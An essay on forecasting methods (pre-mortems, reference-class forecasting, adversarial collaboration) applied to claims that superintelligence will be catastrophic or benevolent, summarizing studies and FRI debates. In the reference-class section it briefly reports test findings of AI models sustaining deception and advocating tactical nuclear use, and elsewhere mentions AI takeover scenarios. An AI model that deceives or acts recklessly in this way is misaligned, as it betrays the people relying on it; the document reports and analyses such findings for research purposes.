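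Organizations that use pre-mortems tend to like them. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US government nuclear sites, reviewed 39 pre-mortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and concluded that they had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. But this is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, because it was the judgment of people who already used the method.

### Lower confidence

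Pre-mortems tend to make people less confident. In a 2010 experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 students evaluate a university's plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some did a pre-mortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique or did none of these. According to Collins, the pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons.

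In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar effect. They gave 53 students a university's plan for getting people to change their passwords after a security breach. Some students imagined that the plan had failed, some imagined that it had succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than the other two groups, and the effect was large (0.81 standard deviations). In a second experiment with 43 students, confidence was about the same whether students did the pre-mortem alone or in a group. That is mildly encouraging for someone who wants to try it alone, though such a small experiment could easily miss a difference.

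Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Nobody found out whether the flu plan or the password plan would have worked, so neither experiment shows that the students' judgments became more accurate. Some students may also have realized that researchers who ask why a plan failed expect a lower rating afterward.

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) found an unwelcome side effect of pre-mortems in *Problems with Premortems*. Across three studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some imagined failing and listed at least two reasons. Depending on the study, others imagined succeeding, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no such exercise.

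People who imagined failing were less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success. But they also blamed more of the result on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. And they were no more likely than the others to try to improve their results, such as by doing more research or updating their prediction.

An optimist about superintelligence might likewise blame the imagined disaster on a reckless rival company or a hostile government. A pessimist might attribute humanity's imagined survival to extraordinary luck. Such explanations identify no flaw in the original argument, and they give the forecaster an excuse in advance. To prevent this, the leader could require that at least half the reasons begin with "I was wrong to assume that...". Klein's instructions include no such rule, and nobody seems to have tested one.

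Confidence can also return too easily. When the students in the flu experiment went on to suggest solutions, confidence rose most among those who had done the pre-mortem. That is sensible if the solutions work, but people may not adopt them. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams making video games and found that they suggested solutions much more easily than they adopted them. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons their project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent it. A common worry was that the game was too complicated, yet few teams simplified it. AI developers who list ways to keep a superintelligence under control could also feel reassured by safeguards they have not built.

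### Do forecasts improve?

No experiment seems to have tested whether a pre-mortem makes forecasts more accurate, and there is no published test of pre-mortems on forecasts about AI. Gandhi and colleagues could have scored their participants' sports predictions, but they reported confidence and explanations instead. The evidence about performance is slightly better. In another experiment from 2017, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises. Half used a pre-mortem to evaluate their plans, and half used a standard military method. The pre-mortem teams committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer. But a team can improve a plan without getting better at predicting its outcome.

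A related technique is to plan a task backward, from the last step to the first. Across four experiments in *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016), people who planned this way expected to finish later than people who planned in the usual order. One of the experiments recorded when people actually finished, and there the backward planners' predictions were less biased. Like a pre-mortem, backward planning starts from an imagined future, but it assumes the task has succeeded.

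Wiese and colleagues also reviewed studies that asked people directly about obstacles. Predictions became more realistic in some of these studies but did not change in others. Wiese and colleagues suggest that people who want to finish soon may dismiss the obstacles they think of, which would be a form of motivated reasoning.

The other technique is scenario training. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) tested it on real questions about world events. They trained some forecasters for about 45 minutes to imagine different futures and use decision trees. Others received training in probability or no training. The table shows average Brier scores for people who worked alone in the first year, on a scale where the worst possible score is 2 instead of 1.

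| Training | Forecasts from the first week | Forecasts from the middle two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Across all the groups, scenario training beat no training by a small but statistically reliable margin, and probability training beat scenario training. The scenario course also warned people against predicting too much change and against giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, so its benefit may have come more from these warnings than from imagining scenarios.

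### How imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Those warnings came from an earlier discovery by Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's researchers. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes his tests of the kind of scenario exercise that consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. One exercise was about whether Canada would break up, at a time when Quebec's separatists were strong. Experts estimated the probability of many specific combinations of events, such as separatist election wins, an economic downturn and various referendum results.

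The possibilities excluded one another and covered every outcome, so their probabilities should have added up to 1. They did when Tetlock asked the simple question. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they added up to 1.58 on average after the exercise. The total was 2.09 among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily see the other side. The hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, were less affected because they dismissed scenarios that didn't fit it.

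Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but here open-mindedness did harm. *Expert Political Judgment* also reports that the effect was greater for specialists than for other educated people, greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity, and greater when scenarios were more detailed.

Adding detail to a prediction should make it seem less likely, because each added step is one more thing that has to happen. But detail also makes a story easier to picture, and people tend to judge what they can easily picture as more likely. This applies both to stories about an AI takeover and to stories in which an AI ends war and cures cancer.

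Making the probabilities add up to 1 afterward did not fully solve the problem. When Tetlock pointed out the contradiction, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes kept much of what the scenarios had suggested. The foxes' adjusted forecasts were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs'. Econlib (2006) also reports that the exercises raised people's probabilities for events that didn't happen.

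The evidence on accuracy is limited because the exercises covered only Canada and the Japanese economy. Quebec's voters rejected independence by about one percentage point in 1995. A slightly different vote might have made the foxes look farsighted, though no result could have justified a total of 2.09.

The main danger of using a pre-mortem on a forecast is that people will still be assuming failure when they choose a probability. The assumption helps them think of reasons for failure, but Tetlock's experts found it hard to set aside. An ordinary pre-mortem also covers only failure. If AI researchers regularly imagine how superintelligence might go wrong and never how it might go right, their estimates of the risk could rise without any new evidence.

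### A two-sided pre-mortem on the benevolence claim

One possible remedy is to do the pre-mortem in both directions. Suppose someone gives the benevolence claim a probability of 70%. Kindness that comes only from training doesn't count, so the claim is true only if a superintelligence does what is right even where its training pushed it the other way.

They then assume that it is 2060 and the claim has proved false, and write down explanations. Next they spend just as long assuming that it has proved true. Finally, they give each explanation a probability.

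| Explanation | First estimate | After scaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| True: understanding what is right was enough to make it act | 40% | 31% |
| True: it was indifferent at first, but it examined its goals and replaced them | 25% | 19% |
| False: it knew what was right and did not care | 35% | 27% |
| False: there were no moral truths to find, so it kept the goals from its training | 20% | 15% |
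| False: it was brilliant at science but bad at ethics, where nothing corrected its mistakes | 10% | 8% |
| Total | 130% | 100% |

The first estimates add up to 130%, so the person has made the same mistake as Tetlock's experts. Dividing each estimate by 1.3 brings the total to 100% and lowers the claim's probability from 70% to about 54%.

The result of that correction depends on how many stories the person happened to write. Suppose they add another failure story, in which the superintelligence behaves well until its owners retrain it to obey them, and give that story 20%. The total rises to 150%, and the claim's corrected probability falls to 43%. Someone who wanted the claim to be true could raise its probability just as easily by adding a success story.

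It is safer to settle the overall split before giving any story a probability. The person reads both lists and considers whether they contain anything the original 70% estimate left out. They might realize they had never considered that a machine could be good at science and bad at ethics, and lower their estimate to 60%. They then divide the remaining 40% among the failure stories, keeping some for failures nobody has thought of. Adding a story makes the other shares smaller but doesn't change the total. This version is untested too, and a vivid story could still influence the overall split.

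Someone who gives catastrophe a 95% probability should also run a pre-mortem, assuming that superintelligences built by present methods exist in 2060 and that people are flourishing. Perhaps training produced decent goals more easily than expected, or several systems of similar strength kept one another in check. If such explanations together seem more than 5% likely, one of the estimates must be wrong. The 95% may have been too high, or imagining survival may have made it seem more likely than it is.

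The stories can also be useful without any probabilities. According to Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Tetlock have suggested using scenarios to generate "question clusters", groups of questions that forecasters can answer and later check. The story about a superintelligence that knows what is right and doesn't care suggests one such question about weaker systems: by the end of 2028, will the most capable AI models be less likely than weaker ones to break rules they can correctly explain? Someone who believes that intelligence brings goodness should expect the answer to be yes, and can check it before a superintelligence exists.

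## Checking predictions against reference classes

Tetlock's experts gave events higher probabilities after picturing them in detail. Reference-class forecasting leaves the details until last. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a starting probability, called the base rate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a class of past cases.
2. Find out how often the outcome happened in that class.
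3. Adjust the rate for whatever is special about the present case.
4. Write down a reason for each adjustment.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management researcher Dan Lovallo set out the idea in 1993. They called a forecast based on the statistics of similar cases the outside view, and a forecast based on the details of the case at hand the inside view. One of their examples was a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. The members guessed it would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how other such teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The expert had already known about the other teams when the members made their guesses, but had guessed much the same as everyone else.

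Checking a prediction against a reference class leaves less room for wishful thinking. A person who wants to finish early can find encouraging details in any plan, but can't change how long other teams took. Wishful thinking can still affect the third step, when the person explains why this case is different, so the fourth step is important. Kahneman's expert thought the team was slightly worse than average, which was a reason to expect even more delay.

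### Where precedents are plentiful

People often ignore their own records when they make predictions. Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), describes a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked the students when they had finished similar work in the past, the students also said one day before the deadline.

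The best-known professional use of reference classes is in construction. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, found that public transport projects cost on average about 20 to 45% more than planners estimated, depending on the type of project, and that estimates had not improved for decades. If earlier rail lines ran 45% over budget, planners who expect a new one to cost $200 million should start from $290 million. Flyvbjerg thinks some planners are too hopeful and others deliberately give low figures to win approval. The correction is the same in both cases, so nobody has to prove a motive. These figures show that planners tend to underestimate costs, but a trial comparing corrected forecasts with uncorrected ones would be stronger evidence that the correction works.

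The Good Judgment Project, which ran the forecasting tournament experiments of Mellers and colleagues, provides randomized evidence. The probability training that beat scenario training taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates, extend past trends and watch for common biases. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training for four years. The training never took more than about an hour. The table shows average Brier scores for people who worked alone, on the scale where the worst score is 2.

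| Year | No training | Probability training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

This gain is modest but reliable, and it takes little effort to achieve. It's harder to say how much of it came from reference classes. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which of ten principles they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts that cited comparison classes, the project's name for reference classes, had an average score of 0.17 after an adjustment for question difficulty. Forecasts with no box ticked averaged 0.37, and those of untrained people averaged 0.49.

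But the forecasters chose which boxes to tick, and better forecasters may use comparison classes more. Forecasts that cited a post-mortem, a review of what went wrong, averaged 1.04. Chang and colleagues think this is because people usually review a forecast after it has turned out badly. Comparison classes also appeared in only 580 of 6,714 explanations.

Two other results count slightly against reference classes as the main reason training helped. In the first year, among the people in Chang and colleagues' analysis, scenario training, which didn't teach base rates, improved scores as much as probability training did. Mellers and colleagues had also suggested that reference classes might help most soon after a question opened, when forecasters had little information. But in the first year training helped early, midway and late while questions were open, and in the second its effect was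 statistically reliable only midway.

Even in geopolitics, the choice of class can matter more than the arithmetic. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies were highly confident that the country had weapons of mass destruction. It had none. Chang and colleagues work out what a base rate would have suggested:

- About 4% of countries had nuclear weapons (8 of 194).
- About 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (26 of 194).
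- About 17% of countries in the Middle East had such weapons (3 of 18).

They argue that the gap between these figures and near-certainty should at least have made analysts hesitate. That's fair, but Iraq had made and used chemical weapons in the 1980s. An analyst at the time could reasonably have chosen the class of countries that had recently used such weapons, and would then have started with a much higher estimate that was further from the truth.

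### The catastrophe claim in four classes

The tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and forecasters could compare them with many past elections, wars and missile tests. No one has a record of past superintelligences, so a forecaster has to use cases that resemble one in some respect. The catastrophe claim has at least four obvious candidates for a reference class.

The first is new technologies that people feared would end humanity. Physicists on the atomic bomb project considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and some people later worried that particle colliders would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. None of these technologies has killed everyone, so the base rate is zero. A forecaster shouldn't conclude that the risk is zero, because a short run of harmless cases can't show that. One standard correction is Laplace's rule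 of succession, which assumes that every possible rate was equally likely before the first case:

Estimated probability = (number of times it happened + 1) / (number of cases + 2)

If the list has 20 technologies, the estimate is 1/22, or about 5%, and with 100 it is about 1%. Someone who wants a lower estimate can get it by adding more examples of groundless panic.

The second class, past predictions of doom, also contains no successes but has many more cases. With 200 failed predictions, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 0.5% chance of being right. But most of these predictions didn't explain how the end would come in a way that a scientist could examine, so their failure is weak evidence about predictions that do. Both classes also suffer from survivorship bias. If any of these fears had come true, nobody would be here to count it, so survivors will always find a rate of zero, however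 dangerous their past was. A better class would be warnings of disasters that leave witnesses, such as floods, epidemics and bank failures, and some of those warnings were right.

The third reference class is more capable species meeting less capable ones. In Australia and the Americas, roughly 70 to 90% of the genera of large mammals (groups of closely related species) died out in the millennia after humans arrived, though researchers disagree about how much of this was due to people rather than a changing climate. In Africa, where large mammals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer, less than a quarter of the genera died out. Of all mammal species alive in 1500, under 2% have since gone extinct. The other human species, including the Neanderthals, all disappeared. A forecaster can therefore get almost any answer from this comparison by choosing which animals to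 count.

The last class is current AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It is the closest to the subject because the catastrophe claim is about systems built by current methods. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, mentions one finding that models kept up deceptive behavior 85% of the time and another that they advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. These are high rates of misbehavior in tests, but no AI system has destroyed humanity. To predict catastrophe from these rates, a forecaster has to estimate how often misbehavior by a much more capable system would be fatal, and the class contains no cases of that.

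| Reference class | Outcome counted | Rough base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 technologies feared as fatal | Human extinction | 0%, or 5% by Laplace's rule |
| 200 predictions of doom | Human extinction | 0%, or 0.5% by Laplace's rule |
| Large mammals in Australia and the Americas | Extinction of the genus | 70–90% |
| All mammals since 1500 | Extinction of the species | Under 2% |
| Present AI models in some tests | Deceptive or reckless behavior | 85–95% |
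| Present AI models in use | Human extinction | 0% |

Someone who averages the classes still has to choose how to weight them, and no data can determine the right weights. Suppose they use two classes, one with a rate of 1% and one with a rate of 80%. If they give the first nine times as much weight as the second, the estimated risk is about 9%. If they reverse the weights, it is about 72%.

The exercise is still somewhat useful for testing extreme forecasts. By Laplace's rule, a person needs nearly 1,000 harmless cases to justify a risk of 0.1%, and 18 fatal cases with no exceptions to justify 95%. Nobody has either record for anything much like superintelligence. People at both extremes must therefore be relying on an argument about how AI or the world works, and they should be able to state it.

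Reference classes don't settle the benevolence claim either. An optimist can cite the abolition of slavery, but a critic can cite how humans, the most intelligent animals, treat pigs. An optimist who dismisses the catastrophe claim because predictions of doom have always been wrong also has to consider predictions of paradise, which have just as bad a record.

### Two camps with opposite starting points

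A study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) shows how people choose among these classes in practice. In 2023, FRI brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%.

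Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the skeptics tended to start from the assumptions that the world usually changes slowly, that new technology takes longer to build and adopt than its promoters expect, and that people respond to dangers as they appear. The concerned group started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which summarizes an interview with one of the researchers, similarly reports that skeptics expect gradual change and think the world is resilient, while concerned experts expect abrupt shifts.

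Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone, even though humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humanity will keep surviving alongside something smarter than itself.

Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries without dying out, so Laplace's rule of succession gives an extinction risk of about 0.03% for the next century. That is a sound estimate for dangers that were present throughout, such as volcanoes and asteroids. But none of those centuries contained a superintelligence, so the calculation can't be used to predict what one would do.

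One skeptic pointed out a weakness in the comparison with other species. People may kill the cockroaches in their homes, but no society has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. A defender can answer that humans didn't set out to eliminate most of the species they wiped out either, but wanted their land or meat. The comparison then depends on whether a superintelligence would want what humans need, which is the question the forecaster started with.

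Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts during the study, one said the reason was a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans arose. This is only one person, but it is how the method should work. The participant had been relying on a comparison, checked the base rate, and found it less alarming than expected.

Honest beliefs could lead either camp to choose the reference class that suits it, so the choice alone doesn't show motivated reasoning. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why the camps reason differently, but suggest that professional training, personality and social incentives may all contribute.

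A turnabout test, which checks whether people apply the same standard to other predictions, may reveal more. Skeptics who doubt predictions of extinction because change is usually slow should be equally doubtful when a company promises that AI will cure most diseases within ten years. People in the concerned group tended to say that base rates are a poor guide because AI will be so unlike anything before it, so they should be just as wary of the base rate for large mammals.

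### Is it an outside view at all?

Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works for students' homework. He compares it to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many draws. The new case resembles the past cases as closely as they resemble one another, and the same forces are probably at work each time. He objects to people who choose a loose comparison for AI, call it the outside view, and treat any further argument as a sign of bias.

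Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side bases its prediction on a different reference class. A forum user known as taw classed the belief that AI will transform the world with other beliefs in a coming new world, which taw said had never been right. The economist Robin Hanson's class consisted of the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Growth became much faster each time. Farming populations doubled about every 860 years, while the industrial economy doubled about every 15. Hanson projected that the next such change would bring a doubling time of one or two weeks. Yudkowsky chose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggest that people who expect things to go on roughly as before will look foolish.

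These classes lead to three different forecasts, and whichever comes true, its supporter will be able to say afterwards that the resemblance was obvious. Yudkowsky preferred to drop analogies and reason about causes, making only weak and vague predictions. That advice is hard to reconcile with his later, confident claim about catastrophe, unless the causal argument has become much stronger since.

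Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion and had written far more about AI than that one projection. He thinks the inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Outside views use surface features whose value is widely known, while inside views use more theoretical ideas and longer chains of inference. So he thinks anyone who relies on an idea such as "self-improving" should look at how well similar ideas have served other forecasters. This is a good answer to the charge that he was trying to end debate, but it doesn't show that four growth spurts, spread over hundreds of millions of years, are enough to forecast a fifth.

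The argument predates these posts and appears in a 2005 mailing-list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. One writer proposed a reference class of all events that someone had predicted and called unprecedented. Researchers could count how many came true and how long they took. The other writer objected that if a class isn't immediately obvious, you can't make one up and call it an outside view. The proposal improves on most analogies because people could agree on the membership rule before anyone knew the answer. They would still have to decide which events were truly unprecedented and whether to count vague predictions.

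Daniel Kokotajlo, the most worried of Carlsmith's reviewers in the earlier comparison, had once urged people to use the outside view more, but in 2021 he recommended that they stop using the phrase. He had heard people apply it to extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias by intuition, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He had the impression that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Research supports using reference classes in certain conditions, and he thought the other habits gained undeserved prestige by sharing the name.

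In reply, one reader doubted that most intellectuals use outside views too much, and suggested that people who give up a bad outside view may replace it with an even worse inside view. Another thought the method no more open to motivated reasoning than any other. Nobody has measured either claim. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's post described how people would abuse the method. They would search selectively for a class that supports a conclusion they have already reached, and the label would then hide the reasoning behind their choice. Kunda described people searching their memories in the same selective way.

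### Making the choice harder to bend

Four safeguards could limit this search:

- Name the classes before looking up their rates.
- Let an opponent choose one of them.
- Say in advance what would disqualify a class.
- Report the whole range of rates, with the weights.

The first works only if people don't already know the rates. Most people who argue about AI know that the world hasn't ended and that mammoths are extinct. They could still commit to choices whose effect on the rates they don't know, such as whether to count African mammals, or how well known a panic must be to go on the list. Nobody seems to have tested this with reference classes. The closest evidence is Celniker and Ditto's finding that people's wishes and beliefs affect how they judge a study once they know its results.

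A person who considers an opponent's reference class has to explain a rate they would rather ignore. A supporter of the catastrophe claim would have to say why feared technologies are a poor guide, and a skeptic would have to say why large mammals are. This method hasn't been tested directly either. It probably won't produce agreement, since the FRI participants had each other's comparisons in front of them for weeks and hardly converged, but it may still produce better reasons.

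By the rule that Yudkowsky's barrel suggests, a comparison is only an analogy if the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another. Applied strictly, this rule excludes every class in the table except perhaps present AI systems, and a system that could overpower its developers would differ from present systems in the respect that matters most. A forecaster who adopts the rule has to say that there is no usable base rate, and can't then bring back a favorite class as common sense. A looser rule might admit only cases in which one side could outplan the other. This would remove the failed prophecies and keep the mammals, so a skeptic should have a say in the rule before anyone applies it.

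Reporting the range shows how little evidence may be behind a single figure. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Between one and four of the six sides have stars, but someone who has to give a single probability might reasonably say one in three, the share among the sides they have seen. Similarly, a person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% may have strong evidence on both sides or almost none. Lohn recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. No one knows whether this makes anyone's judgment less biased. It is also easy to widen a range by adding a far-fetched reference class, so both sides of a dispute should agree on which classes are serious enough to include.

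One concerned participant in the FRI study said that the different starting points given by different reference classes should "at least cast doubt on extremely confident starting points". Only instruction in using reference classes has been part of a randomized test of forecasting accuracy, and that test combined it with other lessons and used questions that resolved within months. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a later study in which experts beat simple base rates over 25 years on some kinds of political question, though they were much less accurate over that period than over the first two years.

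Reference classes are more useful for checking a prediction's premises than for checking the whole prediction. Predictions of catastrophe usually assume that developers will have only one chance to get a superintelligence right. A critic can estimate how often engineers succeed at the first full-scale attempt with a new kind of machine by counting successes among the maiden flights of rockets or the first runs of new reactor designs. An optimist may object that developers will have practiced on many weaker systems first. Rocket engineers also test their engines on the ground before a launch, so the two sides could compare programs that tested a lot with programs that tested little to see how much difference practice made.

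## Adversarial collaboration between people who disagree

Two sides that compare rocket programs will learn something only if they agree beforehand which programs to count and what the answer would mean. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree settle such questions with each other and then look for the evidence together. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Each side restates the other's view until the other side is satisfied with the summary.
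2. The two sides agree on tests that could tell their views apart.
3. Each side predicts the results and writes down how they would change its mind.
4. They run the tests, often with a neutral referee, and publish the results jointly.

Adversarial collaboration can work even if nobody is impartial, because each side will look hard for flaws in the evidence the other likes. Written predictions also make it awkward to reject a test after seeing the result.

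### Kahneman's method and its record

Daniel Kahneman named adversarial collaboration and became its best-known advocate. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) describes his 2003 complaint that scientific disputes without structure or standards are needlessly bitter and make no progress.

Psychologists had tried something similar by 1988. Gary Latham had found that people worked about as well toward goals someone else set for them as toward goals they had helped to choose. Miriam Erez had found that they did worse with assigned goals. The two designed experiments together, with a colleague as referee, and traced much of the conflict to their instructions. Latham had given people a reason for an assigned goal, while Erez had only stated the goal. Kahneman's collaboration with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, published in 2001, ended with the two still disagreeing about what their results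 meant.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that views had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One scholar thought that people rarely change their minds but "just open them a little wider". Most found the work harder than an ordinary project and rated the results more highly. However, these scholars had all finished or nearly finished their projects, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied to the survey.

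### From a tournament to a collaboration

FRI tried to get experts and superforecasters to persuade each other in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The participants worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but Rosenberg and colleagues report that neither group changed the other's views much. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

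Critics thought the tournament had not been a fair test of persuasion. Some superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, the discussion covered a dozen other topics, and participants wrote less as the months went on. To address these objections, FRI designed the smaller, more intensive study whose two camps favored different reference classes. It ran in April and May 2023. FRI published a report on it in 2024, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published it in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

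The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The study's researchers expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%.

For eight weeks, participants argued on an online forum and had a video call with someone from the other camp every two weeks. On the calls they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's belief about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

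The study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Carlsmith had, as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A superintelligence that took power and left most people alive would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of the risk from 65% to 55%, partly because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely.

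The persuasion was also lopsided. The researchers gave the skeptics background reading that made the case for concern and arranged three question sessions with AI risk experts, which most of the skeptics attended. They do not describe giving the concerned group comparable reading or sessions that made the case for skepticism.

| Risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
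| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they didn't clearly move in either direction. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the political and public response to AI risk. GPT-4 had come out just before the study began, and governments were starting to react, so the news may have lowered these forecasts as much as the debate did.

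Anyone can check a forecast by asking whether they expect to revise it in a particular direction. If they do, they should already have revised it that way. One skeptic estimated a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward, and so raised it tenfold, from one in a hundred million to one in ten million.

### Four possible explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons why the camps might disagree:

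- They had not properly engaged with each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They disagreed about matters that go beyond AI.

The researchers found moderate evidence against poor engagement. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the researchers judged that the lists mostly matched what the other side would have said. However, they never asked participants whether their opponents had understood them, which the method's first step requires. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's view left out the first argument that group gave, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

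Different expectations about the years before 2030 explained little of the camps' disagreement. If they had mainly disagreed about what would happen by then, their forecasts should have converged when they supposed that a particular event had happened, but they rarely did.

The groups' longer-run forecasts explained more of their disagreement. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers asked when AI might first cause any of three bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in typical well-being to less than 4 on a 10-point scale. The table gives each group's median answers, which need not add up to 100%.

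| When a bad outcome from AI happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. Both groups also thought it very likely (88% and 90%) that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about how soon AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and powerful systems that would not be widely deployed.

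Some of this agreement comes from counting milder disasters. On whether AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, the medians were still 12% and about 0.02%. But the thousand-year answers change what the skeptics' 0.12% means. The study's main question had a deadline, which the catastrophe claim does not, so a skeptic could give a tiny probability because superintelligence seemed far off, without believing that it would be safe. To compare two people's views on how superintelligence would behave, a study should ask for a probability that assumes it already exists.

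The researchers also thought the camps differed about more than AI, especially in how far they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Two opponents could usefully start by doing the same, because each kind of dispute has to be resolved differently. They can settle a definition by agreement and may be able to settle a causal premise by experiment, but an experiment won't settle a moral one.

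### How much would an answer change someone's mind?

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the best of them using two measures. The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own belief. The value of discrimination is how much closer the answer should bring two people's beliefs.

Suppose someone gives existential catastrophe a 25% chance and sees a 20% chance of some encouraging event by 2030. If it happens, they will lower their estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by how likely they are, the two new estimates have to average out to the present one:

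0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

A person whose figures fail this test is contradicting themselves. The expected size of the change, ignoring its direction, is about 7.5 percentage points:

0.20 × 18.8 + 0.80 × 4.7 = 3.76 + 3.76 ≈ 7.5

The researchers preferred a logarithmic scale, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than a move from 15% to 18%. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, the formula is:

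Value of information = P(C) × K[P(U given C), P(U)] + P(not C) × K[P(U given not C), P(U)]

K[p, q] = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability forecasts are. It is zero when they are the same. With base-10 logarithms, the crux in the example is worth about 0.013. An oracle who revealed for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.244 to the same person, so the crux is worth about 5% as much.

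That percentage depends heavily on the scale. In percentage points, the oracle would move this person by 37.5 points on average, and the crux's 7.5 points are 20% of that. On the logarithmic scale, the best crux was worth about 5% of an oracle for the median concerned participant and about 10% for the median skeptic.

The averaging rule also limits how likely a skeptic can consistently think it is that they will greatly raise their estimate. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. A skeptic who expects only small changes may therefore just be reasoning consistently.

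For the value of discrimination, the researchers measured the distance between two people by adding K in both directions. They then compared the present distance with the expected one:

Value of discrimination = D now − [w × D if C happens + (1 − w) × D if C does not happen]

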